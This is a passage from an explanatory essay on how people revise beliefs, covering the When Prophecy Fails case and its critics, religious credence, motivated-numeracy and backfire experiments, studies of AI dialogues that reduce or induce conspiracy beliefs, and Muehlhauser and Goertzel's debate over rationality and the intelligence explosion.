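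Eric Mandelbaum doubts that people change their beliefs in a Bayesian way at all. He thinks the mind has something like a "psychological immune system", which protects the beliefs a person cares about. Failed predictions offer one way to compare the two views. In Gershman's formula, a failed prediction lowers confidence in the central belief at least slightly, unless the person was certain of it. The best-known evidence that failure can make believers more fervent comes from a group that expected a flood in 1954.

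### When Prophecy Fails

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her and her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at the student health centre of what is now Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter read about the prediction in a newspaper. They joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers, and published *When Prophecy Fails* in 1956.

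They reported that the group had made little effort to win converts before the date and had refused most interviews. On the night of 20 December its members went out to the garden several times to meet saucers that did not come. Early the next morning Martin wrote down a new message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The members then telephoned the newspapers themselves to announce it, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols outside and hoped again for a saucer. The psychologists concluded that the failure had made the committed believers more eager to convert others, and that Martin and the Laugheads kept a faith that was "firm, unshaken and lasting".

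Festinger explained such behaviour by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. A believer who has lost his job over a prophecy cannot get it back by admitting that the prophecy was false, and he cannot deny that the flood failed to come. He finds it less painful to accept an auxiliary hypothesis that explains the failure, such as the "Christmas message". Other people's agreement makes the explanation easier to believe, so he looks for converts. The theory does not imply that his confidence rises. He may recruit because it has fallen and he wants reassurance, so even if the book were accurate, it would not by itself show that the failure had strengthened anyone's belief.

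But the book may not be accurate. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared it with the researchers' notes, newly available in Festinger's papers, and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been looking for converts for months. In the spring of 1954 Martin wrote down several messages with instructions to spread the news. According to the book, Charles Laughead sent his first announcement to editors and apparently none of them published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September and a sequel in October. Local parents' associations had objected to Martin's contact with children.

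The psychologists also described similar visits in different ways. In early December a man came to sell Martin a cemetery plot, and she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The psychologists described this as an oddity from a period when the group did little recruiting. On 18 December Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the psychologists presented this as an example of the group's new zeal.

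Some of Kelly's evidence about early recruiting is weaker than the rest. Riecken's note that publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing" also dates from 18 December. By then the saucers had already failed to arrive once when expected, so the psychologists could count the proselytizing as a reaction to failure. The magazine articles and the messages from the spring don't have this problem.

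### The researchers' part in the events

The notes also show that the observers took an active part in the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. Riecken told one member that he belonged to two mystical brotherhoods, and he wrote that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, introduced herself to the Laugheads with an invented dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of such people as independent confirmation of her prophecy. Williams later pretended to write messages from space for a member she disliked. When a psychologist came to check on the Laughead children, whose aunt feared that their parents were neglecting them, Williams and a colleague worked to get her to drop the inquiry.

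On the night itself, Martin first produced a message that explained the failure poorly. Riecken mocked it and walked out of the house, and Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered with a long speech about everything he had given up. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. "I have to believe." Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone, and Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing what became the Christmas message.

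These events are therefore poor evidence of how a group behaves without interference. Martin might have found a better explanation without Riecken, but she had just seen a man she revered reject her first attempt and then recover his faith. Laughead's speech fits dissonance theory very well, and nothing suggests he was insincere, but he gave it because one of the researchers who proposed the theory had asked him for reassurance.

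### What the believers kept

Kelly says that the group quickly abandoned the prophecy. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no leadership and no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of the *Saucerian*, another UFO magazine, that she had not really expected spacemen to pick her up physically. An article about alien footprints that Lillian Laughead published in February 1955 did not mention the flood. Martin later taught under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers filled twenty-four volumes with her teachings, none of which cont
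ains a defense of the prediction or the Christmas message.

"Abandoned" could mean several things here. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally took back the prophecy, and he accepts that members acted for some days as if the Christmas message were true. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space, and later studied them together in Latin America. Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps it was their spirits that had been "lifted". His suggestion gives up the prediction of a saucer in the garden, but reinterprets the prophecy so that it did not fail. Martin's remark to the magazine could be a recantation or a similar reinterpretation.

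If the central belief was that extraterrestrials communicate with humans, it survived, and Martin and the Laugheads gave up the less important belief about a date. The formula would lead us to expect this from people who, like the Laugheads, believed in such messages before they heard of any flood. Kelly replies that Festinger and his colleagues set a stricter test. They held that the facts had refuted the Millerites' belief that Christ would return in 1844, but did not mean that the Millerites should have given up Christianity. By that standard, only belief in Martin's prophecy counts, and it did not last.

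Christian Scholar's Review's *When the Book about When Prophecy Fails Fails* criticises the psychologists for deriving a theory from a single case. They had made their prediction before the night the flood was due, which is better practice, but they then helped to bring about the behaviour they had predicted. Kelly's findings discredit the most famous example of dissonance from outside the laboratory, but they do not refute the theory, which psychologists have since tested in many laboratory experiments.

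### Other prophecies that failed

Kelly also reviews studies of other groups. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a group of Pentecostals who did not show the combination of lasting conviction and new recruiting that Festinger had predicted. Robert Balch and his colleagues studied a Baha'i group in 1983 and found that it was smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic after its prediction failed. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have expected the end of the world several times, found that failed predictions harmed their recruiting.

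Some scholars of religion have put more emphasis on how many groups survive. J. Gordon Melton wrote in 1985 that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups, and Lorne Dawson concluded in 1999 that Festinger had been right to expect many of them to last. Kelly objects that groups which collapse leave little for scholars to study, so survivors are over-represented. When he checked the five groups that Melton had cited as survivors, two had fallen apart at once, one had lost many of its members, and he could not establish what had happened to another. Dawson's list included a Canadian group that, according to Dawson's own source, no longer existed.

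The Jehovah's Witnesses' organisation survived its failed predictions, although the failures made converts harder to find. These studies give little support to the idea that failed prophecy usually makes believers more zealous, and they do not show that it always destroys a religion.

### Religious credence and factual belief

So far this account has treated a religious belief as the same kind of thing as a belief about the weather, only harder to give up. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that it is usually a different attitude. He calls it "religious credence". (The word does not mean a probability here.) According to Van Leeuwen, factual beliefs have three features that religious credences tend to lack:

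- They guide what a person does in every practical setting, not only in special ones.
- They supply background information for her other attitudes, including what she imagines.
- They give way to contrary evidence.

WGBH (2014), a public broadcaster in Boston, illustrates the first two. Children who pretend a lump of Play-Doh is a cookie still know they should not bite it. A person who imagines keeping a cat on Pluto assumes the cat will need food. On this view, religious credences affect thought and action mainly in religious settings, and people draw few conclusions from them elsewhere. They also have distinctive features: believers elaborate them freely, change them when a special authority such as a prophet tells them to, and feel they ought to hold them.

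In another of WGBH's examples, Devon factually believes that humans evolved from earlier primates over 100,000 years ago, and religiously believes that God created them less than 10,000 years ago. If these are two beliefs of the same kind, Devon is inconsistent in the way the shopper is. If they are different attitudes, the conflict may be no more of a mistake than a novelist imagining that Napoleon won at Waterloo.

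In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, Levy rejects the distinction. He argues that many nonreligious beliefs also affect people only in some settings, while beliefs about gods and spirits often guide behaviour well outside religious settings. He concludes that dependence on setting does not show that religious belief is a special attitude. Van Leeuwen replies in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* that the evidence does not fit Levy's own explanation, which is that any belief may shift with how intuitive it seems at the moment. Konrad Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, thinks that religious and factual beliefs differ in content, not in the attitude people take to them.

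Van Leeuwen later developed his view in a book, *Religion as Make-Believe*. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that there are also "true believers", who have a single map of the world with God's creation built into it and reject whatever conflicts with it. It adds that the book offers no systematic evidence of how many religious people belong to each group. The theory may therefore describe some believers well but not religion in general.

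Wise looks like a true believer in most respects. He cut up his Bible alone and at night, outside any religious setting, and expected to lose his career over the result. He also draws many inferences from Genesis, about rocks and animals as well as sin. But his belief does not change in response to evidence, and it rests on an authority. He told Baptist Press that accepting creation is "not a decision of the mind but of the heart", which sounds more like a religious credence than a factual belief. However, someone who was certain that scripture came from an infallible witness would also ignore contrary evidence, and that certainty would be an ordinary belief about the witness. It would help to know where Wise would drill for oil with his own money if conventional geology and a young earth implied different sites.

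Martin's followers fit the theory differently. They prepared for the saucers as people do for something they expect, removing all the metal from their clothes and rehearsing a password. Some left when the first deadlines passed, so they gave up the prophecy in response to evidence. Those who stayed accepted new explanations from Martin and took encouragement from Brother Henry, as people with religious credences would. The prophecy may have been a factual belief for some members and a religious credence for others, and several probably never held it firmly in either way. The psychologists counted only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended the meetings in Michigan.

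### Premise, attitude and loyalty

A person who rejects a conclusion because she holds a different premise reasons the same way as everyone else. Wise is the clearest example, and some religious objections to the idea of superintelligence have the same form. Both sides agree that the conclusion follows, so repeating this doesn't help an opponent. He has to discuss the premise or, like Falk, the conditional that connects it to the conclusion.

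If Devon never meant a religious belief as a description of prehistory, showing that it contradicts the fossils will have little effect, and Devon may reasonably feel that the critic has missed the point. The critic can still ask Devon not to use the belief as a factual premise elsewhere, for instance when a school board decides what biology teachers should teach.

Loyalty to a group can keep someone from giving up a belief he has begun to doubt. Laughead told Riecken that he had "cut every bridge", and after Christmas Martin asked anxiously whether he had sounded as if he was "selling out". One observer thought the members who gave Martin money for her journey out of the Midwest were helping a friend rather than the sect's cause. If loyalty is what maintains a belief, we should expect the belief to change when a person moves to a different group, regardless of the evidence.

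That test is hard to apply to Martin's group, because the members scattered within a few weeks of the flood failing to come. Festinger and his colleagues blamed the group's legal troubles for its collapse. Martin fled because she feared being committed to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight for custody of their children. Kelly thinks the failed prophecy was enough to break up the group. Some members walked out before the final deadline, while the group was still together, which supports his view, but they were also among the less committed.

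Wise made his decision alone, and it seemed to set him against the scientists he hoped to join. He has since worked at Christian colleges that welcome his view, which may make it easier to keep. But biologists who accept evolution also work mostly among people who agree with them, and people don't usually conclude from this that the biologists believe it out of loyalty. The loyalty Wise describes is to Jesus, whom he knew as a friend. He gives that friendship as his reason for trusting scripture, so his loyalty is hard to separate from his premise that scripture can be trusted.

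## Political belief: a numeracy experiment and conversations about conspiracy theories

Political psychologists have tried to separate the effects of people's loyalties from those of their premises by showing the same figures to supporters of rival parties. People who are good with numbers should agree with one another more if misreading evidence is only a matter of poor numeracy. But if people misread evidence because they want their own side to be right, those who are good with numbers may be better at reaching the answer they want.

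In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested these predictions against each other in a survey experiment with 1,111 American adults.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Each participant saw a small table of results from an invented study and chose which of two conclusions the results supported. For some participants, the study tested a new cream for skin rashes. For others, the same figures compared cities that had recently banned private citizens from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. *Conditional probability experiment*, a classroom exercise, reproduces the cream version, and *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives the gun version. Participants saw only the counts, and the last column below adds the calculation they needed to make.

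| | Rash got worse, or crime rose | Rash got better, or crime fell | Share that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream, or banned handguns | 223 | 75 | 75 ÷ 298 = 25% |
| Did not | 107 | 21 | 21 ÷ 128 = 16% |

Most of the patients who used the cream got worse, and more users than non-users got worse. Either comparison alone makes the cream look harmful. But the trial had more than twice as many users as non-users, so the correct comparison is between the proportions that improved. A quarter of the users improved, compared with about a sixth of the non-users, so the results support using the cream. By the same arithmetic, they support the gun ban. The researchers chose the figures so that both of the simpler comparisons would give the wrong answer. Other participants saw the table with its column headings swapped, which reverses the right answer.

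Participants only had to say what the figures supported. A supporter of gun rights could have answered correctly and added that one study proves nothing, just as participants in the belief-bias experiments could say that an unbelievable conclusion followed from the premises without believing it.

Overall, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer, more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also took a test of numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers, and got 3.7 questions right on average. Among those who got at least seven right, 75 per cent read the table about the cream correctly, but only 57 per cent did so for the table about guns.

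People's politics made no real difference to how they read the table about the cream, but a large difference to how they read the one about guns. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model of the answers to estimate how much more likely a person with seven correct answers on the numeracy test was to read the gun table correctly than a person with three. The figures are in percentage points, with the margin of error in brackets.

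| | Right answer suits their politics | Right answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (± 20) | 11 (± 20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (± 16) | 3 (± 16) |

Numeracy helped participants find the right answer mainly when that answer fit their political views, so the political gap was wider among the more numerate. Among participants with low numeracy, those whose views fit the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose views did not. Among participants with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points.

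Kahan and colleagues attribute this to what they call *identity-protective cognition*. One person's opinion about guns has practically no effect on crime, but she may lose her friends' trust if her opinion shocks them. She is therefore better off believing what her group believes. If she is numerate and notices that 223 is larger than 107, she stops there when she likes the result and does the full calculation when she doesn't. Kahan and colleagues consider this rational for the individual, though it can be disastrous for a society if everybody does it.

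Their estimate of what numeracy adds is imprecise. The gap grew by 20 points, give or take 16, so the true figure could be as small as 4. Only about a tenth of the sample, roughly 110 people across the four versions, got seven or more numeracy questions right. Nobody had predicted that a participant with average politics and average numeracy would be 26 points more likely to find the right answer when the table showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed a decrease. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected such a ban to fail. If so, that expectation affected the answers about as much as politics did among the less numerate.

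### Attempts to repeat the result

Kahan's group later reported similar results from a large online sample, but other researchers have mostly failed to find that numeracy makes people more partisan. Persson and colleagues did not find this effect in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several more failed replications and describes the science as unsettled. Some of the early failures were open to dispute. When Ballarini and Sloman reported that they could not reproduce the effect, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), in a post on Kahan's site, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication.

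*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports a stronger test, which covered five contentious issues and used a large probability sample, drawn at random from the whole population instead of from volunteers. Participants read the table more accurately when the result suited their politics. But the more numerate participants were more accurate whether the result suited them or not.

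Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, had found the same with 1,202 people recruited online. Each participant read six tables, on subjects that included gun control, climate change and welfare. But by an oversight, the shortcuts usually led to the right answer. In one of the harder tables, 25 patients who used the cream got better and 7 got worse, while 32 of those who did not use it got better and 18 got worse. The cream does help (78 per cent improved, against 64 per cent), but a person who only notices that 25 is more than 7 will also conclude that it helps. Kahan's explanation is about whether people look past a misleading first impression, and in this study the first impression was seldom misleading.

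Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a problem about immigration policy. They report that they reproduced the motivated-numeracy effect but found no evidence for the surprising part of the original claim, that polarisation is greater among the highly numerate.

Even the ordinary partisan gap does not appear in every study. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine equally well, although the parties had quarrelled bitterly over all of these. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that bias fell considerably when they simplified the problem, but Baker and colleagues found that the problem's difficulty had no effect on bias.

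The partisan gap is therefore fairly well supported, at least for some issues, but there isn't good support for the claim that skill with numbers widens it. People who are good with numbers usually seem to get more answers right, including unwelcome ones.

### Expectation without a motive

A partisan gap can arise without loyalty. Baker and colleagues report the objection that Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about gun bans, and that it is reasonable for people to take their earlier beliefs into account.

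Suppose a participant does a rough calculation, which she thinks has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and it favours the ban. Before she saw the table, she thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that such a study would favour the ban. By Bayes' rule, her credence that the table favours it should now be:

0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37

She should therefore answer that the table does not favour the ban. Someone who does the same rough calculation but initially put the chance at 80 per cent should end up at about 90 per cent. The two give opposite answers even if neither cares how the study turned out.

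If her calculation were 95 per cent reliable, her credence would rise to 0.83 and she should trust it. On this account, earlier beliefs should matter less to people who are good at arithmetic, which is the reverse of what Kahan and colleagues reported. But expectations may also affect whether people check a result. People add up a column of figures again when the total surprises them, even if they don't care whether it is higher or lower. If numerate participants checked only surprising results, they would produce Kahan's pattern without any desire to protect their standing in a group.

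Some participants may also have read the table correctly but answered with their own opinion, such as that gun bans increase crime. People find it difficult to separate what a piece of evidence implies from what they believe overall.

Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for prior beliefs and still found that participants were more accurate when the result suited their politics. This counts against the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a survey measures prior beliefs only roughly, and a person's party may be evidence of something about those beliefs that the survey didn't capture.

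### Corrections that backfire

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a more dramatic kind of resistance in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Students read mock news articles containing a misleading claim, and some also read a correction. One article suggested that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003, and the correction described an official report that it had no stockpiles of them. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than those who did not read it. This became famous as the *backfire effect*.

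Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and almost never found it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were embarrassing for their own side. One version of the question about Iraqi weapons did produce a backfire, but the effect disappeared when Wood and Porter used simpler wording.

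A correction could backfire on someone who reasons perfectly well if she distrusts its source enough. For example, a reader might give an alleged government scandal a probability of 0.5. She might also expect a pro-government newspaper to print a denial 90 per cent of the time if the scandal were real, but only 60 per cent of the time if it were not. If the newspaper then prints a denial, she should raise her probability to 0.6. Wood and Porter's results suggest that few people distrusted the corrections this much.

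Researchers disagree about how much corrections help. One meta-analysis of 75 studies of misinformation about science put the average benefit at 0.11 of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from no benefit. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, dispute that conclusion. Even the original estimate gives little support to the idea that corrections backfire, since its margin of error runs from a very slight harm (0.04) to a modest benefit (0.26). Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes another meta-analysis, in which fact-checking and alternative explanations modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

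### Arguing with a language model

Most corrections are short and the same for everybody, so they may not address the evidence that convinced a particular reader. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to answer each believer individually. It was OpenAI's newest language model at the time and is several generations old now.

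Participants first described a conspiracy theory they believed in their own words, gave their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then exchanged arguments for three rounds with the model, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them to give up the belief. This took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

The researchers give an example in *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, an article for a general audience published in Slovene. People who think the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 often point out that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. The model's reply confirms this but adds that, according to the American Institute of Steel Construction, burning jet fuel is hot enough to reduce the strength of steel by more than half, which is more than enough to bring down such a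 tower.

The believer had reasoned by modus ponens: the fuel could not melt the steel; if it could not, the planes could not have brought down the towers; therefore the planes did not bring them down. The model's reply did not dispute his first premise, but it gave him a reason to reject the conditional. He might have reasoned perfectly from his premises for twenty years without learning this fact about steel.

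Participants' belief in the theory they had described fell by about 20 per cent on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on the scale. About a quarter said afterwards that they no longer believed it. The conversations reduced belief in old theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, and in newer, more partisan ones about COVID-19 and the 2020 American election. Belief also fell among people who had started out certain or had called the theory important to how they saw the world. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker who examined the model's claims rated 99.2 per cent of them true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false.

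The reduction was still there two months later. But only participants in the first of the two experiments took part in that follow-up, so the evidence that the reduction lasts comes from a minority of the sample.

Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell. Logic does not require this, because someone can consistently give up the theory about 11 September and still believe that NASA faked the moon landings. But a person who thinks officials have kept one enormous crime secret has some reason to think they could hide another, and she loses that reason when she gives up the first theory. She may also have learned that a striking piece of evidence can have an ordinary explanation. These beliefs support one another without entailing one another, so a model of belief that includes only entailments would leave out the connection.

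In 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the study, issued an expression of concern about its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a programming error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of the original 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20 per cent. Nyhan, who helped make the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

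### What makes the conversations work

The content of the arguments seems to matter more than who delivers them. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, the conversations reduced belief whether participants thought they were talking to a machine or a human. This counts against the explanation that believers listen to a machine because they think it is impartial. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in other ways, testing eight versions with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted through most of the changes.

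A model can draw on decades of published rebuttals to old theories, but New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments on events so recent that hardly any existed. Researchers recruited 1,514 believers in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and again soon after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a model reduced belief here too, although investigators still knew little about what had happened. The researchers had instructed the model to question how participants reached their conclusions and to acknowledge when nobody yet had enough information. Perhaps some believers change their minds because they see how little evidence they have, even when nobody can offer them a better account.

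Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a series of four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The models were reliably more persuasive than the humans, who included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. This was true even when the humans chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000.

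The models' advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. The advantage also extended to behaviour, with models more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. All the conversations were in writing, so the result may not hold for face-to-face canvassing.

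Conversations with a large language model can also lead people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans, who discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*). If a persuader could make either side of a question equally convincing, finding its case convincing would tell someone nothing about which side was true. She would have to check the facts it gave her, and a model can produce them much faster than she can look them up. It would then be sensible for her not to accept its conclusion on the spot, even if she could not fault any of its premises.

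### Doubting a premise and refusing a conclusion

Costello and colleagues think that many believers in conspiracy theories are fairly rational people with bad information. That fits the quarter who gave up their theory within ten minutes, but it is less clear whether it fits the rest, who still believed theirs to some degree. Some of them may have been refusing to follow the evidence. However, the model's claims did not entail that their theory was false, and they could not verify those claims during the conversation, so a drop in belief from 80 to 64 may be about right.

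The numeracy experiments are a better test of whether people refuse to accept a conclusion, because they don't depend on trust in research. A participant who thinks all research on guns is corrupt can still work out what the figures in front of her support. Partisans nevertheless made more mistakes when the right answer was unwelcome, and in the study by Stagnaro and colleagues their earlier beliefs did not fully account for this. So political commitment probably does interfere moderately with drawing conclusions on some issues, but it seems to do so by affecting whether people work the answer out. Most of these participants probably never reached a conclusion they would have had to refuse, unlike Carroll's Tortoise, who saw what followed and declined to believe it.

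Distrust of a source is harder to assess, since it can be a good reason or an excuse. A voter who rejects a newspaper's report on crime because the paper has often been wrong has given up a premise, which she is entitled to do. If she quotes the same paper whenever its reports suit her, distrust is not her real reason. An experimenter could test for this by asking people to judge a study's methods before and after they learn its result. A person whose opinion of the methods falls sharply after she sees the result may still argue, as Adams's bound allows, that an incredible result is evidence of bad methods, but then she has to be very sure that the result is incredible.

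The present evidence suggests that ideological resistance comes mostly from people's premises. They lack a relevant fact, doubt the one they hear, or start from a different expectation. They accept facts more often than the stories about backfire suggested. But these experiments probably make people look more flexible than they are in ordinary life. The participants had agreed to take part, read what the researchers gave them, and could change their minds without anyone they knew finding out. Charles Laughead had already lost his job when he told Riecken that he could not afford to doubt. A party activist whose friends and income depend on his opinions is in a similar position, and an anonymous eight-minute conversation is a poor guide to what he would do.

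## Muehlhauser and Goertzel on what a rational approach to superintelligence is

Luke Muehlhauser let arguments change both what he believed and how he lived. In *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser (2013) explains why he came to take seriously an argument about machines that convinced him to quit his job. He grew up an evangelical Christian, and in the chapter *My Own Story* he writes that losing his faith taught him how easily he could be confident of things he had no evidence for. He started a popular atheist blog and began reading about the psychology of reasoning, which led him around 2010 to a paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good. Good wrote that if a machine far surpassed people in every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

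Muehlhauser says this followed directly from things he already believed. He had not noticed because "humans do not automatically propagate their beliefs". He spent a week looking for counterarguments and then accepted that an explosion was likely if science kept progressing. He moved from Los Angeles to Berkeley, and the Singularity Institute, which studied the safety of advanced AI, later hired him.

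Part of Good's reasoning is valid. If a machine is better than people at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one, then it is better at designing machines. An explosion needs a further premise, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, states in his interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Suppose each improvement a machine makes to itself allows another one *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, improvements of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on never add up to more than 2. If *k* is 1.5, the first ten add up to about 113. Muehlhauser may already have believed that *k* would stay above 1, but in that case his conclusion depended largely on that belief.

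Muehlhauser also imagines a critic who says that he was raised to expect a super-powerful being to end the world, and found a replacement when he lost his faith. He admits that he is drawn to "epic" things and that his psychology is some evidence of how far to trust him. Yudkowsky has less patience with such objections. When Horgan called the technological Singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky answered that nobody can forecast facts about computers by psychoanalysing people, since some people will be escapist whatever the facts are. The two answers are compatible. If Muehlhauser would have been attracted to the idea whether or not it was true, his conversion is weak evidence for it, but doesn't make it any less likely.

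### Technical and semi-formal rationality

Muehlhauser writes in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, another chapter of the book, that his understanding of rationality is the main reason he takes machine superintelligence seriously. He divides *technical rationality* into a normative part (logic, probability theory and decision theory) and a descriptive part (the psychology of how people depart from them). He defines a cognitive bias as a way of violating one of the three theories. *Epistemic* rationality aims at true beliefs, and *instrumental* rationality aims at achieving one's goals, whatever they are.

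The definition doesn't settle some hard cases. For example, rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion is unbelievable is a mistake in logic, but Oaksford and Chater partly defend it with probability theory, which is also on Muehlhauser's list.

In *The Laws of Thought*, Muehlhauser says that he won't get far in discussing the intelligence explosion with anyone who rejects these theories, and that such people will end up arguing that human intelligence runs on magic or that machines become more benevolent as they become more intelligent.

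Ben Goertzel, the chairman of the AI company Novamente, was building a system called OpenCog, which he hoped would reach human-level intelligence. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) begin by agreeing that such intelligence will probably arrive this century, that it will transform the world, and that it could be an existential risk. Goertzel had once tweeted William Burroughs's remark that rational thought is a failed experiment, and Muehlhauser suspected that, like scientists and theologians, the two of them disagreed about how to reason.

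Goertzel replied that he had tweeted it because it was funny, and that he was a great admirer of logic and science. But he distinguished technical rationality from what he called "semi-formal" rationality, the broader kind that has produced science, mathematics and technology. He thinks even this has done little to explain consciousness or ethics, and he suspects it may not be able to fully explain precognition and extrasensory perception, which he believes are probably real. He said technical rationality has no comparable track record, and the theorems that supposedly justify it do not apply to minds with limited computing power.

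### The theorems

One of these theorems comes from the physicist Richard Cox. Suppose we measure plausibility with numbers, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. Call the rule that combines them F. There are two ways to work out the plausibility of "A and B and C": combine A with B and then add C, or combine B with C and then add A. If *x* is the plausibility of A, *y* that of B given A, and *z* that of C given both, the two methods agree only if:

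F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

With some technical assumptions, the only rules that satisfy this equation are equivalent to multiplication after rescaling the numbers. A similar argument about negation shows that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Muehlhauser concludes that anyone who accepts logic and these minimal assumptions has accepted probability theory "whether you know it or not". Like Levi's claim, this is about commitment, and it depends on the premises being as modest as he says. In 1999 Joseph Halpern published a counterexample to a common version of the theorem, and defenders have had to state the technical assumptions more explicitly.

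Bruno de Finetti argued instead from betting, treating an agent's credence in a claim as the price at which it will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. Suppose A entails B, but the agent has a credence of 0.80 in A and only 0.50 in B. This violates the laws of probability, since B must be at least as probable as A. The agent buys a bet on A for 0.80 and sells one on B for 0.50, so it is down 0.30 before either bet pays.

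| What is true | The agent receives on A | The agent pays on B | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | −0.30 |
| B but not A | 0 | 1 | −1.30 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |

The agent could gain only if A were true and B false, which is impossible. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. De Finetti showed that any agent whose credences break the laws of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book, and other mathematicians proved that agents whose credences obey those laws are not.

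Like the shopper, the agent can remove the conflict in several ways, such as raising its credence in B to 0.80 or making both credences 0.65. If it declines to bet, it loses nothing, but its two credences are still inconsistent.

For decisions, Muehlhauser relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent who chooses between gambles and whose preferences satisfy four conditions:

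- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly as good.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Independence*: mixing both gambles with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which it prefers.

We can then assign each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher *expected utility*. This is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In Muehlhauser's example, a man with an injured leg wants an ice cream from across a freeway and could send his young daughter for it. Getting the ice cream has a utility of 40 for him, and her death has a utility of −274,000. If sending her gives a 60 per cent chance that he gets the ice cream and a 5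 per cent chance that she dies, its expected utility is 24 − 13,700 = −13,676.

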